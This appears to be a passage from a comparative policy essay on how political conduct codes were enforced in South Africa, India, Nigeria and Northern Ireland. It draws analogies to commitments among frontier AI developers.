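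The fourth step was the weak one. Publicly disowning supporters is embarrassing, but a party leader may gain more from frightening a rival than he loses by apologizing. The arbitrator could not fine or expel a party, and if a breach remained unresolved, the chair could only call the national leaders to a meeting within 30 days. The ANC told its members in a 1991 guide that the accord would be "a legal and binding agreement", but as Spies pointed out, the National Peace Committee could not in practice take a party to court for breaking the code. The drafters knew about this gap, and in the accord's last clause the signatories committed to discuss enforcing the code by statute.

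A separate body, the Goldstone Commission, chaired by the judge Richard Goldstone, was responsible for finding out who was behind the violence. It had the force of law because parliament had created it under an act of 1991. Anyone could ask it to investigate, and it could also start its own inquiries. It could compel witnesses to testify and, with a warrant, enter any building, question members of the security forces and seize their records. Its one built-in weakness was that it reported to the state president, who could decide how much of its reports to publish, although his own police and army were among the suspects.

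Olukotun records that the commission carried out 467 investigations and filed 46 reports. It also brokered an agreement on rules for mass rallies. In November 1992 its investigators searched a secret office of military intelligence, and the following month De Klerk suspended or retired 23 officers. Before the 1994 election it exposed members of the police as organisers of a "third force" that had been stirring up violence. These were the most serious consequences anyone faced under the peace structures, and they came from the only body that could compel access to evidence. However, they fell on individual officers, and no party faced comparable consequences.

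The accord's text does not mention the peace monitors who became its best-known figures. They began to appear at marches in bright vests, standing between hostile crowds. Estimates of their number are about 15,000 (Spies) and, for the April 1994 election, 18,500 (Olukotun). After a right-wing gunman murdered the popular ANC and Communist leader Chris Hani in April 1993, organisers of a memorial service in Cape Town expected 10,000 people and 50,000 came. Groups of two or three hundred young men repeatedly charged towards the police, but a line of monitors between the two sides held until the end of the rally. The police then opened fire with buckshot and rubber bullets, killing one person and injuring 150.

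### Did the accord save lives?

The count of deaths from political violence does not look like a success:

| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 3,699 |
| 1991 (accord signed in September) | 2,706 |
| 1992 | 3,347 |
| 1993 | 3,794 |
| 1994 (election in April) | 2,476 |

Olukotun gives the figures for 1991 to 1993, and the South African Institute of Race Relations, a research body, counted the other two. Deaths rose by 40 per cent between 1991 and 1993, but the 1993 toll was only about 3 per cent above that for 1990. A critic of the peace accord can measure from 1991 and a defender from 1990. Neither is clearly wrong, because the violence rose and fell with the constitutional negotiations as well as with anything the peace committees did.

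Peter Gastrow, who took part in the process and wrote an early study of it, conceded that the accord had not ended political violence. He argued that most of the deaths occurred in KwaZulu-Natal and in the industrial region around Johannesburg, so the accord may have worked elsewhere. Olukotun found this unconvincing, because those two areas held over 60 per cent of the economy and the parties had most to fight over there. Gastrow argued more convincingly that local committees could do less as open clashes gave way to night-time massacres by gunmen from outside, because the killers did not belong to the community and were not represented on the committees.

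Simply comparing places with and without committees would be misleading. Quiet towns often saw no need for a committee and asked for help only after fighting had started, when the two sides were barely speaking. Committees therefore clustered where violence was worst. Yet the researcher Mark Shaw found that, once running, committees in the most violent regions were often among the most effective, judged by attendance, frequency of meetings and disputes settled.

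The most favorable judgments come from people who worked inside the system. Susan Collin Marks, a member of the Western Cape regional committee, wrote that the committees were often all that stood between "a fragile equilibrium and chaos". Goldstone said that no sensible person could doubt that the violence would have been much worse without them. Both saw the work up close, but they also had a stake in believing that it mattered. A Scotland Yard officer who observed the 1994 election had less at stake, and he thought the peace structures had probably saved it at an operational level. Nobody can now settle the question from the records, because many of the minutes and monitors' reports disappeared when the new government closed the peace structures from September 1994.

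Critics also objected to the accord's design. The organisation International Alert judged that it addressed the symptoms of violence but not its causes. The committees meant to rebuild damaged communities achieved little. Local members had no seats on the national bodies, so what they learned rarely reached those bodies.

Carmichael's *Peacemaking and Peacebuilding in a Divided Society* argues that the accord broke a deadlock and allowed constitutional talks to begin. Those talks collapsed in May 1992, and Mandela suspended all contact with the government the next month after a massacre of 49 people at Boipatong. The accord could not punish anyone, but it still gave the rivals a place to meet when they had no other. The executive of the National Peace Committee kept meeting every month, and none of the three main parties walked out, according to Carmichael. When Mandela and De Klerk signed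 a new agreement that September, the ANC reaffirmed its commitment to the party code.

### From a pact to a law

For the first election open to all races, in April 1994, parliament put a code of conduct into the electoral law and created an independent commission to run the vote, with tribunals to hear complaints. The permanent version is Schedule 2 of the Electoral Act of 1998. Much of it resembles the 1991 accord. Parties may not use language that could provoke violence, carry weapons at political events, tear down posters or spread false or defamatory allegations about their rivals. They also may not bribe voters, and they must accept the result of an election or challenge it in court.

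The most important change was in who had to sign. In 1991 the Pan-Africanist Congress and the far right could stay outside the accord and carry on campaigning. Under the 1998 Act, every party and candidate must subscribe to the code to get on the ballot, so no party can gain an advantage over the others by refusing. Frontier developers face no such requirement, and Meta could decline to sign the Paris Call and release its next model the following day.

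The Electoral Court decides whether a party has broken the code. Parliament created it in 1996, with an appeal judge in the chair, two other judges and two further members. Its sanctions rise in severity, and it can combine them:

- a formal warning
- a fine of up to R200,000 (R stands for rand, the South African currency)
- loss of the deposit that the party paid in order to stand
- a ban on holding meetings, advertising, canvassing in a given area or receiving state funds
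- a reduction in the number of votes counted for the party
- disqualification of its candidates
- cancellation of its registration

Some breaches are also crimes, for which an individual can go to prison.

This range of penalties lets a court match the punishment to the offence, which the arbitrators of 1991 could not do. But the harshest penalties are hard to use on a large party. Cancelling the ANC's registration would stop millions of people from voting for the party they prefer, and it might start the violence that the code exists to prevent. No court has cancelled the registration of a large party.

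Party liaison committees took over some of the everyday work of the old peace committees. The Electoral Commission uses them to discuss voting arrangements and complaints with party representatives nationally and in each province and municipality. The committees advise but cannot make rulings, which may be why parties can use them to resolve problems such as a missing polling station or a clash over a rally venue without first hiring lawyers.

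### One text message and three courts

In March 2014, seven weeks before a general election, South Africa's Public Protector published a report on building work at Nkandla, the private home of President Jacob Zuma, who also led the ANC. The Public Protector is an independent official who investigates misconduct in government. *Democratic Alliance v ANC election text message was comment* (Le Santo, 2015) explains that police had asked for better security at Nkandla and that officials had at first approved about R28 million. The cost grew to an estimated R246 million. The Public Protector found that Zuma had unduly benefited, but did not say that he had stolen anything.

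The next day the main opposition party, the Democratic Alliance (DA), sent a text message to more than 1.5 million voters in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. The party wrote that the report "shows how Zuma stole your money to build his R246m home" and asked for their votes, according to Polity's *Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Another* (2015).

The ANC could go to court without waiting for the Electoral Commission to act. It argued in the High Court in Johannesburg that the DA had broken two rules. One, in the body of the Act, forbids anyone to publish false information with the intention of influencing an election, and the other, in the code, forbids false allegations about a candidate. The ANC asked the court to stop the message and order the DA, at its own expense, to text every recipient a retraction and an apology.

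That remedy, a message to 1.5 million people admitting to a lie shortly before they voted, would probably have hurt the party much more than a fine. The maximum fine of R200,000 comes to about 13 cents per recipient, which a party with money could treat as a campaign expense.

The High Court ruled for the DA in April and called the message fair comment, as reported in HumanIPO's *Court finds in DA favour over Nkandla SMS*. The ANC appealed to the Electoral Court, which reversed the ruling and found that the DA had breached both the Act and the code. The Act makes the Electoral Court's decisions final, but the DA was able to take the case to the Constitutional Court because it raised a constitutional question about freedom of speech.

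In *Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Another* (2015), the ten judges of the Constitutional Court of South Africa divided into three groups. They agreed on what the message contained but disagreed over whether it was a statement of fact, which could be false, or an opinion about what the report meant.

Five judges held that the message was an opinion. The bans covered only false statements of fact, and the DA had given its reading of a public report that voters could look up and judge for themselves. The five read the bans narrowly, partly because breaking them can lead to prison. Two more judges sided with the DA for different reasons. The other three, led by Raymond Zondo, read the message as a plain claim, unsupported by the report, that Zuma was a thief. The DA won seven to three.

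Lawyers still argue about whether the majority was right. Mail & Guardian's *SMS ruling muddies the waters* (2015) criticised the judges for blurring the line between comment and fact, which voters depend on for reliable information. But the opposite ruling might have deterred people from making true accusations of corruption for fear of punishment, since governing parties often have reason to call such accusations false.

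Two features of the case are more troubling for anyone designing a code than its outcome. The judgment came on 19 January 2015, more than eight months after the election, too late to correct anything voters believed on polling day. And three courts gave contradictory answers about one short, undisputed message, which suggests that the error rate *e* of the earlier model can be high even with independent judges, full legal argument and no missing evidence. The severity of the penalty also had a drawback, since it was one of the reasons the judges demanded a clearer breach.

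### The elections of 2026

The Electoral Commission has since tried to make part of the process faster. Before the municipal elections of 4 November 2026, it issued a separate code on disinformation. A party that learns it has published something false or misleading must retract and correct it within 36 hours, and parties must clearly label material made with AI (ITWeb, *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation*, 2026). Complaints go to a platform called Real411, run by Moxii Africa, which investigates them and recommends remedies to the commission and to social media companies. By 20 October the commission had received more than 700 complaints, many about misused photographs and AI-generated content (Patel, *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok*, 2026). The 36-hour deadline suits faked photographs, but it would not have helped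 with the Nkandla message, because the DA denied that it had made a false statement at all.

The hardest recent test again involved Zuma. He had broken with the ANC, and his new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), came third in the 2024 general election. MK insisted that the commission had manipulated the results. On 25 September 2026 the Electoral Court dismissed MK's challenge, finding its reasoning and evidence "not sound" (Cotterell, 2026, *Electoral Court rules that MK party's 2024 election case is 'flawed'*). That day Zuma pledged that MK would follow the rules of the coming election, but he still maintained that it had been robbed (Simelane, 2026, *Zuma pledges no 'trouble' at polls but still insists MK was robbed*).

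A month later two MK leaders, one of them Zuma's son Duduzane, repeated the allegation at a public event, and the commission made an urgent application to the High Court in Durban. The case ended without a judgment. On 10 November, six days after the vote, MK announced that the commission had agreed to withdraw its application and that the party would drop its opposition. allAfrica's *MK Party Says It Has Buried the Hatchet With Electoral Commission* (2026) adds that MK had told its youth leader to be more careful and now acknowledged the rulings that had cleared the commission. No one paid a fine, but MK backed down publicly. An arbitrator could have ordered roughly the same in 1991, but this time a court could have ruled on the matter if the party had refused.

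### Was it the court or the next election?

There are two possible explanations for why the large parties now mostly keep to the code. They may comply because a court can punish them, which is the outside penalty *F* in the earlier model. Or they may comply because each expects to stand again in later elections and values future dealings enough to hold back even without a court.

The timing supports the second explanation. Deaths fell by about a third in 1994, two years before parliament created the Electoral Court. Inkatha had threatened to boycott that year's election and joined only a week before the vote. It won the province of KwaZulu-Natal. It also received three seats in Mandela's cabinet, because the interim constitution guaranteed cabinet posts to any party with at least 5 per cent of the seats in parliament. De Klerk's National Party came second, and he became a deputy president.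 Both losing parties therefore had positions to protect and another election to prepare for.

South Africa also managed without the outside guarantor that Walter thought civil wars usually needed. The ANC and the National Party rejected international mediation, and the United Nations sent only about 50 observers in 1992. Detailed power-sharing terms seem to have partly taken the place of a guarantor, as they had in Walter's example of Sudan.

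MK's conduct supports the same conclusion. In May 2024, nine days before the vote, the Constitutional Court barred Zuma from standing, and his party contested the election anyway. More than 300 people had died in riots after a court jailed him for contempt in 2021, so his supporters were capable of a more violent response. If MK believed its claim that the election was stolen, it had good reason to reject the next one. But it also had 58 seats in parliament and hoped to win more in the towns, which it could do only by taking part.

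An expected election cannot be the whole explanation, however. The ANC, Inkatha and the National Party all knew in 1992 that an election was coming, but the killing got worse. They did not yet know who would run it, or whether the losers would get another chance. A party holds back for the sake of the next contest only if it believes that contest will be fair, and an independent commission and courts give it reason to believe so. These institutions may therefore help mainly by raising *d*, the worth of the future, rather than by deterring anyone with *F*.

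The assurance works only if governing parties accept such rulings too. In September 2026 the Electoral Court refused to reinstate 181 ANC council candidates whose papers the party had not submitted properly (Mzangwe, 2026, *Electoral Court dismisses ANC case over councillor candidate submissions*). The ANC appealed, and the Constitutional Court restored all 181. The commission then extended the same relief to 32 other parties in the same position (SAnews, 2026, *IEC gives similarly affected political parties relief after Constitutional Court ruling*). February and Oxtoby (2026) argued in *ConCourt's elections judgment again raises questions of inconsistency* that the ruling damaged the rule of law and public trust in judges. If voters and smaller parties come to think that the highest court favours the largest party, the courts will lose the reputation for impartiality that helps losing parties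 accept defeat.

Court enforcement of the code has not ended the assassination of councillors and local officials, especially in KwaZulu-Natal. Many of these murders arise from fights over posts within a single party, which a code between parties does little to prevent. A politician who would lose his income along with his seat may also be unwilling to accept defeat and wait for the next election.

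An AI company that expects one lead to decide the race permanently is more like the parties of 1992 than those of 2026. This evidence suggests that a fine would restrain it less than a convincing reason to think it could survive coming second. The South African case alone cannot show how much the court added, because the court and the habit of regular elections developed at the same time. India and Nigeria come closer to showing the court's separate effect, because their parties also expect to compete in future elections but sign codes that no court enforces as law.

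## India and Nigeria: election codes without the force of law

Indian parties have campaigned under a common code since the 1960s, and Nigeria's presidential candidates now sign a peace accord before each election. No court enforces either as law. India has a permanent Election Commission that rules on complaints, whereas Nigeria relies on a committee of respected elders who can only persuade. Neither case clearly shows what a court would add, because both countries already punish election bribery and violence as crimes, and losing candidates in both can ask judges to overturn the result. The two cases are more useful for studying who should appoint the adjudicator and what happens when signatories distrust that adjudicator.

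### How India's parties got a code

India's election code began in Kerala, where the state administration drew up rules for the parties before the 1960 election, according to The Week's *Model Code of Conduct for elections originated in 1960* (2024). The Election Commission circulated similar rules nationally in 1962 and issued a "Minimum Code of Conduct" in September 1968. According to The Wire, S. P. Sen Verma, who then headed the Commission, saw the code as a "moral order" that he had to persuade the parties to accept.

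The timing probably helped him. Congress, which had governed India since independence, had just lost control of seven states. A party could be in government in one state and in opposition in the next, so a rule against abusing office would protect it in some states and restrain it in others. The Commission added a section on the governing party in 1979, two years after Congress first lost power nationally.

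Governments mostly ignored the code until T. N. Seshan, a career civil servant, became chief election commissioner in December 1990. The text was much the same as under his predecessors, but he enforced it, mainly by postponing elections, which loses a candidate money and momentum without requiring a conviction. When the governor of Himachal Pradesh campaigned for his son in another state, Seshan postponed the vote in the son's constituency, and the governor resigned. In August 1993 Seshan announced that he would hold no elections anywhere until the government accepted his authority over officials and police on election duty, and the Supreme Court had to step in.

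The government responded in October 1993 by appointing two more commissioners, who could outvote Seshan. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1995, and the three commissioners still decide by majority when they disagree. Seshan's admirers credit him with calmer and cleaner elections, but the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that reviews public policies, cautions that the code was one of many factors. Seshan also pushed for voter identity cards and wider use of national police.

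### What the governing party may not do

The code takes effect as soon as the Commission announces an election and lapses when the election is over. It applies across the whole country during a general election, but only in the state concerned during a state election. Because the code freezes much government business, the Commission agreed with the government in 2001 that it would ordinarily announce an election no more than three weeks before the formal notification.

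Many of the rules resemble South Africa's, such as those against bribing voters or breaking up a rival's meeting. The most distinctive part deals with the party in power. Under the text in the Election Commission of India's *Compendium of Instructions On Model Code of Conduct* (2015), once the Commission has announced an election, ministers may not:

- announce grants, or promise roads or drinking water
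- lay foundation stones for new projects
- make ad hoc appointments that could sway voters
- mix official visits with campaigning, or use government aircraft, vehicles or staff for it
- advertise the government's achievements at public expense
- keep helipads, meeting grounds and government guest houses for their own party

Only a party in office can do these things, so the rules remove an advantage its rivals lack. The Commission has filled in the details by letter. Its compendium lists 114 instructions, including one from 1998 about a state-funded iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan, for 10,000 guests at a chief minister's home.

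Two gaps in the code favour the government. The prime minister is exempt from the limits on ministers' visits, according to the Election Commission of India's *Model Code of Conduct* (2024), a training guide for officials. And a government can spend freely until the day the election is announced. On 26 September 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched a scheme that paid 10,000 rupees each to 7.5 million women in Bihar. The Commission announced Bihar's election ten days later. The code allows payments to continue to people a government has already selected.

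### From complaint to campaign ban

A complaint about a speech or a rally usually goes through these steps:

1. A party, a voter or one of the Commission's own observers reports a breach. Officials also film public events, and since 2018 voters have been able to send in photographs and videos through a phone app.
2. Local election officers send the Commission the facts, with a transcript if the complaint concerns a speech.
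3. If the commissioners see a case to answer, they send the politician a notice with a deadline for replying, often of a day or two.
4. The commissioners consider the reply. They can drop the matter, issue a warning, publicly censure the politician or ban him from campaigning, usually for one to three days.

Campaign bans became prominent in April 2019, when the Commission barred Yogi Adityanath, a chief minister from Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), for 72 hours and the opposition leader Mayawati for 48, both over appeals to religion. It acted the same day the Supreme Court questioned it about its failure to curb such speeches. Missing three days at the height of a campaign is a real loss for a popular speaker, and unlike the Nkandla ruling in South Africa, the punishment comes while it can still affect the vote.

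No statute lays down this procedure or the bans. The Commission relies on Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. The Supreme Court has held since 1978 that the Commission can use this power where legislation is absent or insufficient. The limits of the power are uncertain. In 2020 the Commission removed Kamal Nath, a former chief minister, from the Congress party's list of star campaigners, the leaders whose travel costs do not count towards a candidate's spending limit. The Supreme Court suspended the order within days and doubted that the Commission had the authority to make it.

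The Commission's control of the campaign timetable still gives it strong influence over parties. In May 2019, after street fighting in Kolkata, it ended campaigning in nine West Bengal constituencies most of a day early. But the order took effect only at ten in the evening, after Modi had held his two rallies there, and opposition parties accused the Commission of delaying it for him.

Publicity helps too, and the training guide tells officials to publish a register of breaches by star campaigners. The Commission can also suspend or withdraw its recognition of a party, which can then lose exclusive use of the symbol that many voters look for on the ballot. It has never done this to a large party for breaking the code, probably for the same reason that no South African court has cancelled a large party's registration.

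Finally, the police can prosecute many breaches, because bribing or intimidating voters, stirring up hatred between religious communities and disrupting rivals' meetings are crimes in their own right. But none of the offences in the guide covers promising a road or laying a foundation stone. The rules that restrain the party in power therefore depend almost entirely on the Commission's willingness to confront it.

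### Can the Commission judge the prime minister?

During the 2019 general election, opposition parties complained about speeches by Modi and Amit Shah, then the BJP's president. ThePrint reported that the Commission took no action for almost a month, until the Supreme Court ordered it to decide by 6 May. The Commission then cleared both men in every case it decided. In one speech, Modi had mocked the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi for choosing to stand in a constituency where Hindus, the majority in India, are a minority. In another, he had invoked India's air strike at Balakot, in Pakistan, while appealing to first-time voters.

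Ashok Lavasa, one of the three commissioners, dissented in at least five of these matters, according to The Hindu. He wanted the published orders to record his view. When the other two refused, he stopped attending meetings on the code, writing that his presence was "irrelevant and meaningless", ThePrint reported. According to The Quint, the Commission ruled on 21 May that it would record minority opinions only in quasi-judicial matters, where it acts like a court. It excluded complaints under the code from that category, even though it can respond to them by barring a politician from campaigning for three days.

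The Commission later refused a request to release the dissents, saying that the documents could identify its field officers and endanger them. The Leaflet reported that the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals over access to official records, upheld the refusal. Blacking out the officers' names would have been a narrower way to protect them.

The public knew that the commissioners had split over the prime minister but could not read why, so Modi's supporters and opponents were both free to assume the worst of the other side's commissioners. The majority may still have been right about the speeches. Firstpost argued that Lavasa's complaint went against the Commission's conventions, and there is a practical case for presenting a united position, since a politician banned by two votes to one would call the order partisan. Lavasa was in line to become chief commissioner in 2021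 but left in 2020 for a post at the Asian Development Bank.

In the 2024 general election the Commission avoided addressing the prime minister. Modi had told a rally in Rajasthan that Congress would hand people's wealth to "infiltrators", which his opponents took as a reference to Muslims. On 25 April the Commission sent a notice to J. P. Nadda, the BJP's president, and another to the president of Congress over speeches by Rahul Gandhi, but none to Modi or Gandhi themselves. The Commission reasoned that parties are responsible for their star campaigners. That is a fair reading of their role, but the Commission had sent notices directly to many less prominent politicians. Its final orders came on 22 May, after five of the seven rounds of voting. They told both party presidents to restrain their speakers and made no finding against either man.

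### Who appoints the commissioners

Until 2023 the government alone chose the election commissioners. That March the Supreme Court ruled that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose them until parliament passed a law. Parliament passed one in December, which replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates. The government now has two of the three votes, so it can appoint a candidate over the opposition leader's objection.

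Several petitioners asked the Supreme Court to strike down the new panel. On 23 September 2026 two judges disagreed on whether a larger bench should hear the case, and Justice Dipankar Datta rejected the government's request for one in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026). He also warned of executive control over the Commission and said it must be seen to be independent, according to *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Five judges will take up the challenge on 8 December, according to *SC Constitutes 5-Judge Bench To Hear Challenge To 2023 Law* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

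The petitioners' argument is strong on trust but weaker on how commissioners behave. Governments acting alone appointed both Seshan, who defied them, and Lavasa, who joined the Commission under Modi. Job security may matter as much as how commissioners are appointed. Parliament can remove the chief commissioner only by the procedure for a Supreme Court judge. The other two commissioners are less protected, because the government can remove them on the chief's recommendation, and they hope to succeed him.

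But even a commissioner who does nothing wrong has to convince the losing parties that the Commission is fair. In August 2025 Rahul Gandhi accused the Commission of helping the BJP steal votes, which the Commission denied. Whether or not the charge is true, parties that believe it will not accept the Commission's rulings on the code either.

### Should India make the code law?

A parliamentary committee recommended in 2013 that India give the code statutory force. Politicians would then know in advance the penalty for each breach, and a complainant could go to court if the Commission delayed acting on a complaint about a powerful person. Even though the code lacked statutory force, opponents of the government had to go to the Supreme Court in 2019 to get a decision from the Commission.

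The Commission has resisted the idea, mainly because of time. An election is over in about 45 days, and a trial with appeals takes far longer, so a party could break the rules, win and argue about it afterwards. A statute would also be harder to update. On 9 November 2026 the Commission wrote to five states with elections approaching, extending its limits on serving officials to retired ones whom state governments had rehired. It did this after complaints that some were calling meetings with election staff, as The Hitavada reported in *MCC rules now applicable to retd Govt officials engaged by States* (2026). A statute also carries a political risk because the governing majority would write it, and the majority of 2023 used its law on appointments to give the government control of the panel.

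The case against a full statute looks stronger because so much of the code's value lies in quick orders. A short law could deal with the failures of 2019 without slowing the Commission down, by setting a deadline for each decision and requiring the Commission to publish its reasons and any dissent. Lavasa asked for much the same at the time, though such a law would not settle the quarrel over appointments.

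### Nigeria's pledge

More than 800 people died in riots after Nigeria's 2011 presidential election, which began among northern supporters of Muhammadu Buhari, a former military ruler who had lost to President Goodluck Jonathan, a southerner. Both men stood again in 2015. On 14 January 2015 they and other candidates signed the Abuja Accord at a workshop organised by two offices in Jonathan's administration, according to ICIR's *2015 Election*. The sponsorship could have discredited the accord, but Emeka Anyaoku, a former Commonwealth secretary-general, chaired the event and Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, attended.

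The *Abuja Peace Accord* has five points. The candidates promised to campaign on issues, without religious incitement or ethnic profiling, and to avoid statements that could incite violence. They accepted monitoring by a National Peace Committee of respected statesmen and women, religious leaders and traditional leaders. They declared that the electoral commission and security agencies must be impartial, and they promised to speak out against provocation and violence, including by their own supporters.

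The accord did not define incitement, explain how to make a complaint or set penalties. The electoral commission and the security agencies had not signed it, so its demand that they be impartial bound only Jonathan, to whom the security agencies answered. Within a week of the signing, on 19 January, a state governor from Jonathan's party took out newspaper advertisements suggesting that Buhari, if elected, would die in office like earlier northern leaders. No one was responsible for ruling on whether the advertisements broke the accord.

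Abdulsalami Abubakar, a general who had handed power to an elected president in 1999, chaired the Peace Committee. Two days before the vote, the committee brought Jonathan and Buhari together to sign again, as Channels TV (2015) reported. This time they pledged to respect the outcome of free, fair and credible elections. The loser could still have rejected the result by claiming that the election was not free, fair and credible.

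Jonathan did not. On 31 March, before officials had finished announcing the count, he telephoned Buhari to congratulate him. Buhari had won by 15.4 million votes to 12.9 million, the first time Nigerians had voted a sitting president out. Former militants from Jonathan's home region had threatened war if he lost, but they stayed quiet.

### How much did the accord matter?

Buhari later said the accord had "contributed significantly" to the peaceful outcome, according to the National Daily, but as a signatory and the winner he had little reason to say otherwise. His victory removed the most obvious danger, since the supporters who had rioted in 2011 were now celebrating and the pledge never had to restrain them after a defeat.

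Jonathan also had other reasons to accept the result. The electoral commission had introduced biometric voter cards, which made the count harder to dismiss. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, had flown to Lagos and warned that the United States would refuse visas to anyone who stirred up violence. Jonathan's own character probably mattered as well. The elders may have made his decision easier, but much of their work took place in private, so researchers can check little of it.

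Later elections weaken the claim that the pledge produced the concession. Candidates signed accords before the 2019 vote, but European Union observers put the deaths in election violence at about 150. Atiku Abubakar, who lost to Buhari, rejected the result and went to court. Candidates signed again in September 2022 and February 2023. Bola Tinubu won the presidency with 37 per cent of the vote, and the two main losers, Atiku and Peter Obi, challenged the result up to the Supreme Court, which dismissed their cases. Thugs attacked voters in Lagos during the governors' elections three weeks after the presidential vote. Three elections in a row have passed without riots on the scale of 2011, which is equally consistent with the accords being useful and with losers putting their hopes in the courts.

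The candidates signed a new accord on 18 August 2026, a day before campaigning opened for the 2027 election. One of them, Omoyele Sowore, called it a "ritual" and demanded sanctions, while Obi asked Nigerians to vote against anyone who broke it, as Eboesomi reported in *Tinubu, Obi, Sowore, others sign peace accord ahead of 2027 campaigns* (2026). Voters can punish a violator heavily, but without a ruling each must decide who broke the accord, and many will excuse their own side. The organisers replied to such criticism that the accord rests on the constitution and the electoral law, as Wahab reported in *2027* (2026). Both of those already bind the parties whether or not they sign. Itua argued in *Signed, sealed, ignored* (2026) that the accord's greatest weakness is its lack of legal consequences.

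### A distrusted referee or trusted witnesses

India's Commission can decide within days that a speech broke the code and stop the speaker from campaigning, which Nigeria's elders cannot do. However, a biased referee upsets the bargain in a way that a weak one does not. In the earlier model's first example, a promise held if the chance of detection was at least 22 per cent. Suppose the chance is 40 per cent for an opposition party and 10 per cent for the governing party. The opposition will keep its word and the government will not, and the opposition will soon ask why it should continue. Even a belief that the chances are unequal could have this effect.

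Nigeria's elders attract less suspicion partly because they have no power worth capturing. They are also most useful in the hours while a defeated president is deciding whether to leave, when a ruling would achieve little and a call from a respected general may do more. They can do much less during the months of campaigning, for example when someone buys an inflammatory advertisement.

The two roles could support each other if the trusted people chose the referee, as the chair of South Africa's peace committee could when the parties were deadlocked. Nigeria has never given its elders that power. Its president nominates the head of the electoral commission and the Senate confirms the choice, so Tinubu selected the official who will run the 2027 election, in which he is a candidate. The signatories of the White House Accord have even more control, because they choose their own auditors.

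## Northern Ireland: independent monitors of a paramilitary ceasefire

In Northern Ireland the British and Irish governments shared the choice of monitors, so neither unionists nor nationalists could complain that the other side's government had picked them all. About 3,500 people died there between the late 1960s and 1998 in the conflict known as the Troubles. Unionists, mostly Protestant, wanted the province to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, mostly Catholic, wanted it to join the Republic of Ireland.

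Illegal private armies, or paramilitary groups, fought for both causes, and several had a political party close to them. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) was close to Sinn Féin, the smaller of the two main nationalist parties in the 1990s. On the unionist side, where the paramilitaries are known as loyalists, the Ulster Defence Association (UDA) was close to the Ulster Democratic Party and the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF) to the Progressive Unionist Party. The main groups on both sides declared ceasefires in 1994 but kept their weapons. The parties could therefore promise peace while denying that they controlled the armed groups.

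### The price of a seat at the talks

Talks on a settlement stalled in 1995 because unionists and the British government wanted the IRA to give up some weapons first. Republicans, the nationalists who backed or excused the use of force, replied that nobody had asked for this before the ceasefire. The two governments turned to three outsiders led by George Mitchell, a former US senator. The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), as the three called themselves, concluded that no paramilitary group would disarm before talks, whatever anyone thought of the demand. It proposed that each party pay for its seat with a "total and absolute commitment" to six principles, soon known as the Mitchell Principles:

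1. to use only democratic and peaceful means of resolving political issues
2. to work for the total disarmament of all paramilitary groups
3. to let an independent commission verify that disarmament
4. to renounce force, or the threat of it, as a way of influencing the talks, and to oppose its use by others
5. to abide by any agreement and use only peaceful methods to change it
6. to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, with which paramilitaries policed their own districts, and take effective steps to prevent them

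Handing over rifles would have required a sacrifice from the IRA, whereas a party could affirm the six principles without giving anything up. The principles became a serious commitment only because a party could lose its seat at the talks for breaking them. They also bound parties, not armed groups. Sinn Féin affirmed them in September 1997, after the IRA had restored the ceasefire it broke in 1996. Within days, an IRA spokesman said the IRA had problems with parts of them.

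Mitchell and his colleagues also suggested that the groups disarm a little at a time during the talks, with each step matched by some political progress, much as Schelling's two donors alternate small gifts. No group took up the suggestion before the talks ended.

### Two expulsions in four weeks

Under Rule 29 of the talks, anyone could complain to the chairmen, including Mitchell, that a party had "demonstrably dishonoured" the principles. The chairmen passed the complaint to all the parties, but the two governments ruled on it.

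The Ulster Democratic Party was the first party that had to leave the talks. On 23 January 1998 the UDA, using its cover name of Ulster Freedom Fighters, in effect admitted killing Catholics, and three days later the governments ruled that its party could not stay. Weekly Worker's *Sinn Fein seeks court judgement* reported that the governments expected to readmit the party at the end of February.

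Sinn Féin's case was harder because the IRA admitted nothing. Gunmen in Belfast killed Brendan Campbell on 9 February and Robert Dougan the next day. According to the British Government's *Sinn Fein and the Mitchell Principles*, the chief constable of the province's police concluded, partly from secret intelligence, that the IRA had carried out both murders. On 16 February Mo Mowlam, the British minister for Northern Ireland, presented the accusation at the talks, which were then meeting in Dublin. The small cross-community Alliance Party lodged its own complaint the next day.

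The British and Irish governments describe the hearing in their *Governments' Statement on the Suspension of Sinn Féin from Talks* (1998). Sinn Féin won an extra day to prepare and three adjournments totalling more than four hours. Its president, Gerry Adams, disavowed all killings and said he firmly believed that the IRA had kept its ceasefire. The party argued that the IRA must answer for itself, and that the police had not charged the suspects in Dougan's murder with IRA membership. It also objected that the British government had started the case and would help to decide it. The minutes in CAIN (1998), an online archive at Ulster University, record a complaint that ministers had already answered the question on which they were consulting the parties.

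The objection was fair, because one government had supplied the evidence, made the charge and judged it. Other parties said they had seen too little evidence to know who the killers were. The governments answered that the process was "a political not a legal one". The Irish government was a partial safeguard, because it consulted its own police commissioner and badly wanted Sinn Féin to stay. It is unlikely to have agreed to the expulsion if it had thought the British had invented the charge.

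One reason the governments gave for their ruling was dangerous because, alongside earlier cases, it would have taught armed groups that lying could help their parties stay in the talks. The governments noted that the IRA had not explicitly denied the murders, whereas it had denied planting a bomb at Markethill in September 1997, after which Sinn Féin kept its seat. The UDA's party had lost its place because the UDA admitted its involvement.

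Both exclusions were short. The governments expected Sinn Féin to return on 9 March, less than three weeks later, if the IRA kept its ceasefire in word and deed, and they promised to stay in contact meanwhile. The Irish Times' *Governments keep door open for Sinn Fein* compared the terms to a diagram for a soft landing and explained that the Ulster Unionists, then the largest unionist party, would have walked out if Sinn Féin had gone unpunished. Sinn Féin knew that the others were about to settle the province's future without it. It returned later in March, and both expelled parties backed the Belfast Agreement of 10 April 1998, under which unionists and nationalists would govern together.

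The exclusion was a weak deterrent, since the governments had punished two murders with less than three weeks' absence from the talks. But they could impose a short exclusion on a party with many voters. It probably did more to keep the Ulster Unionists in the talks than to frighten the IRA.

### Destroying weapons in secret

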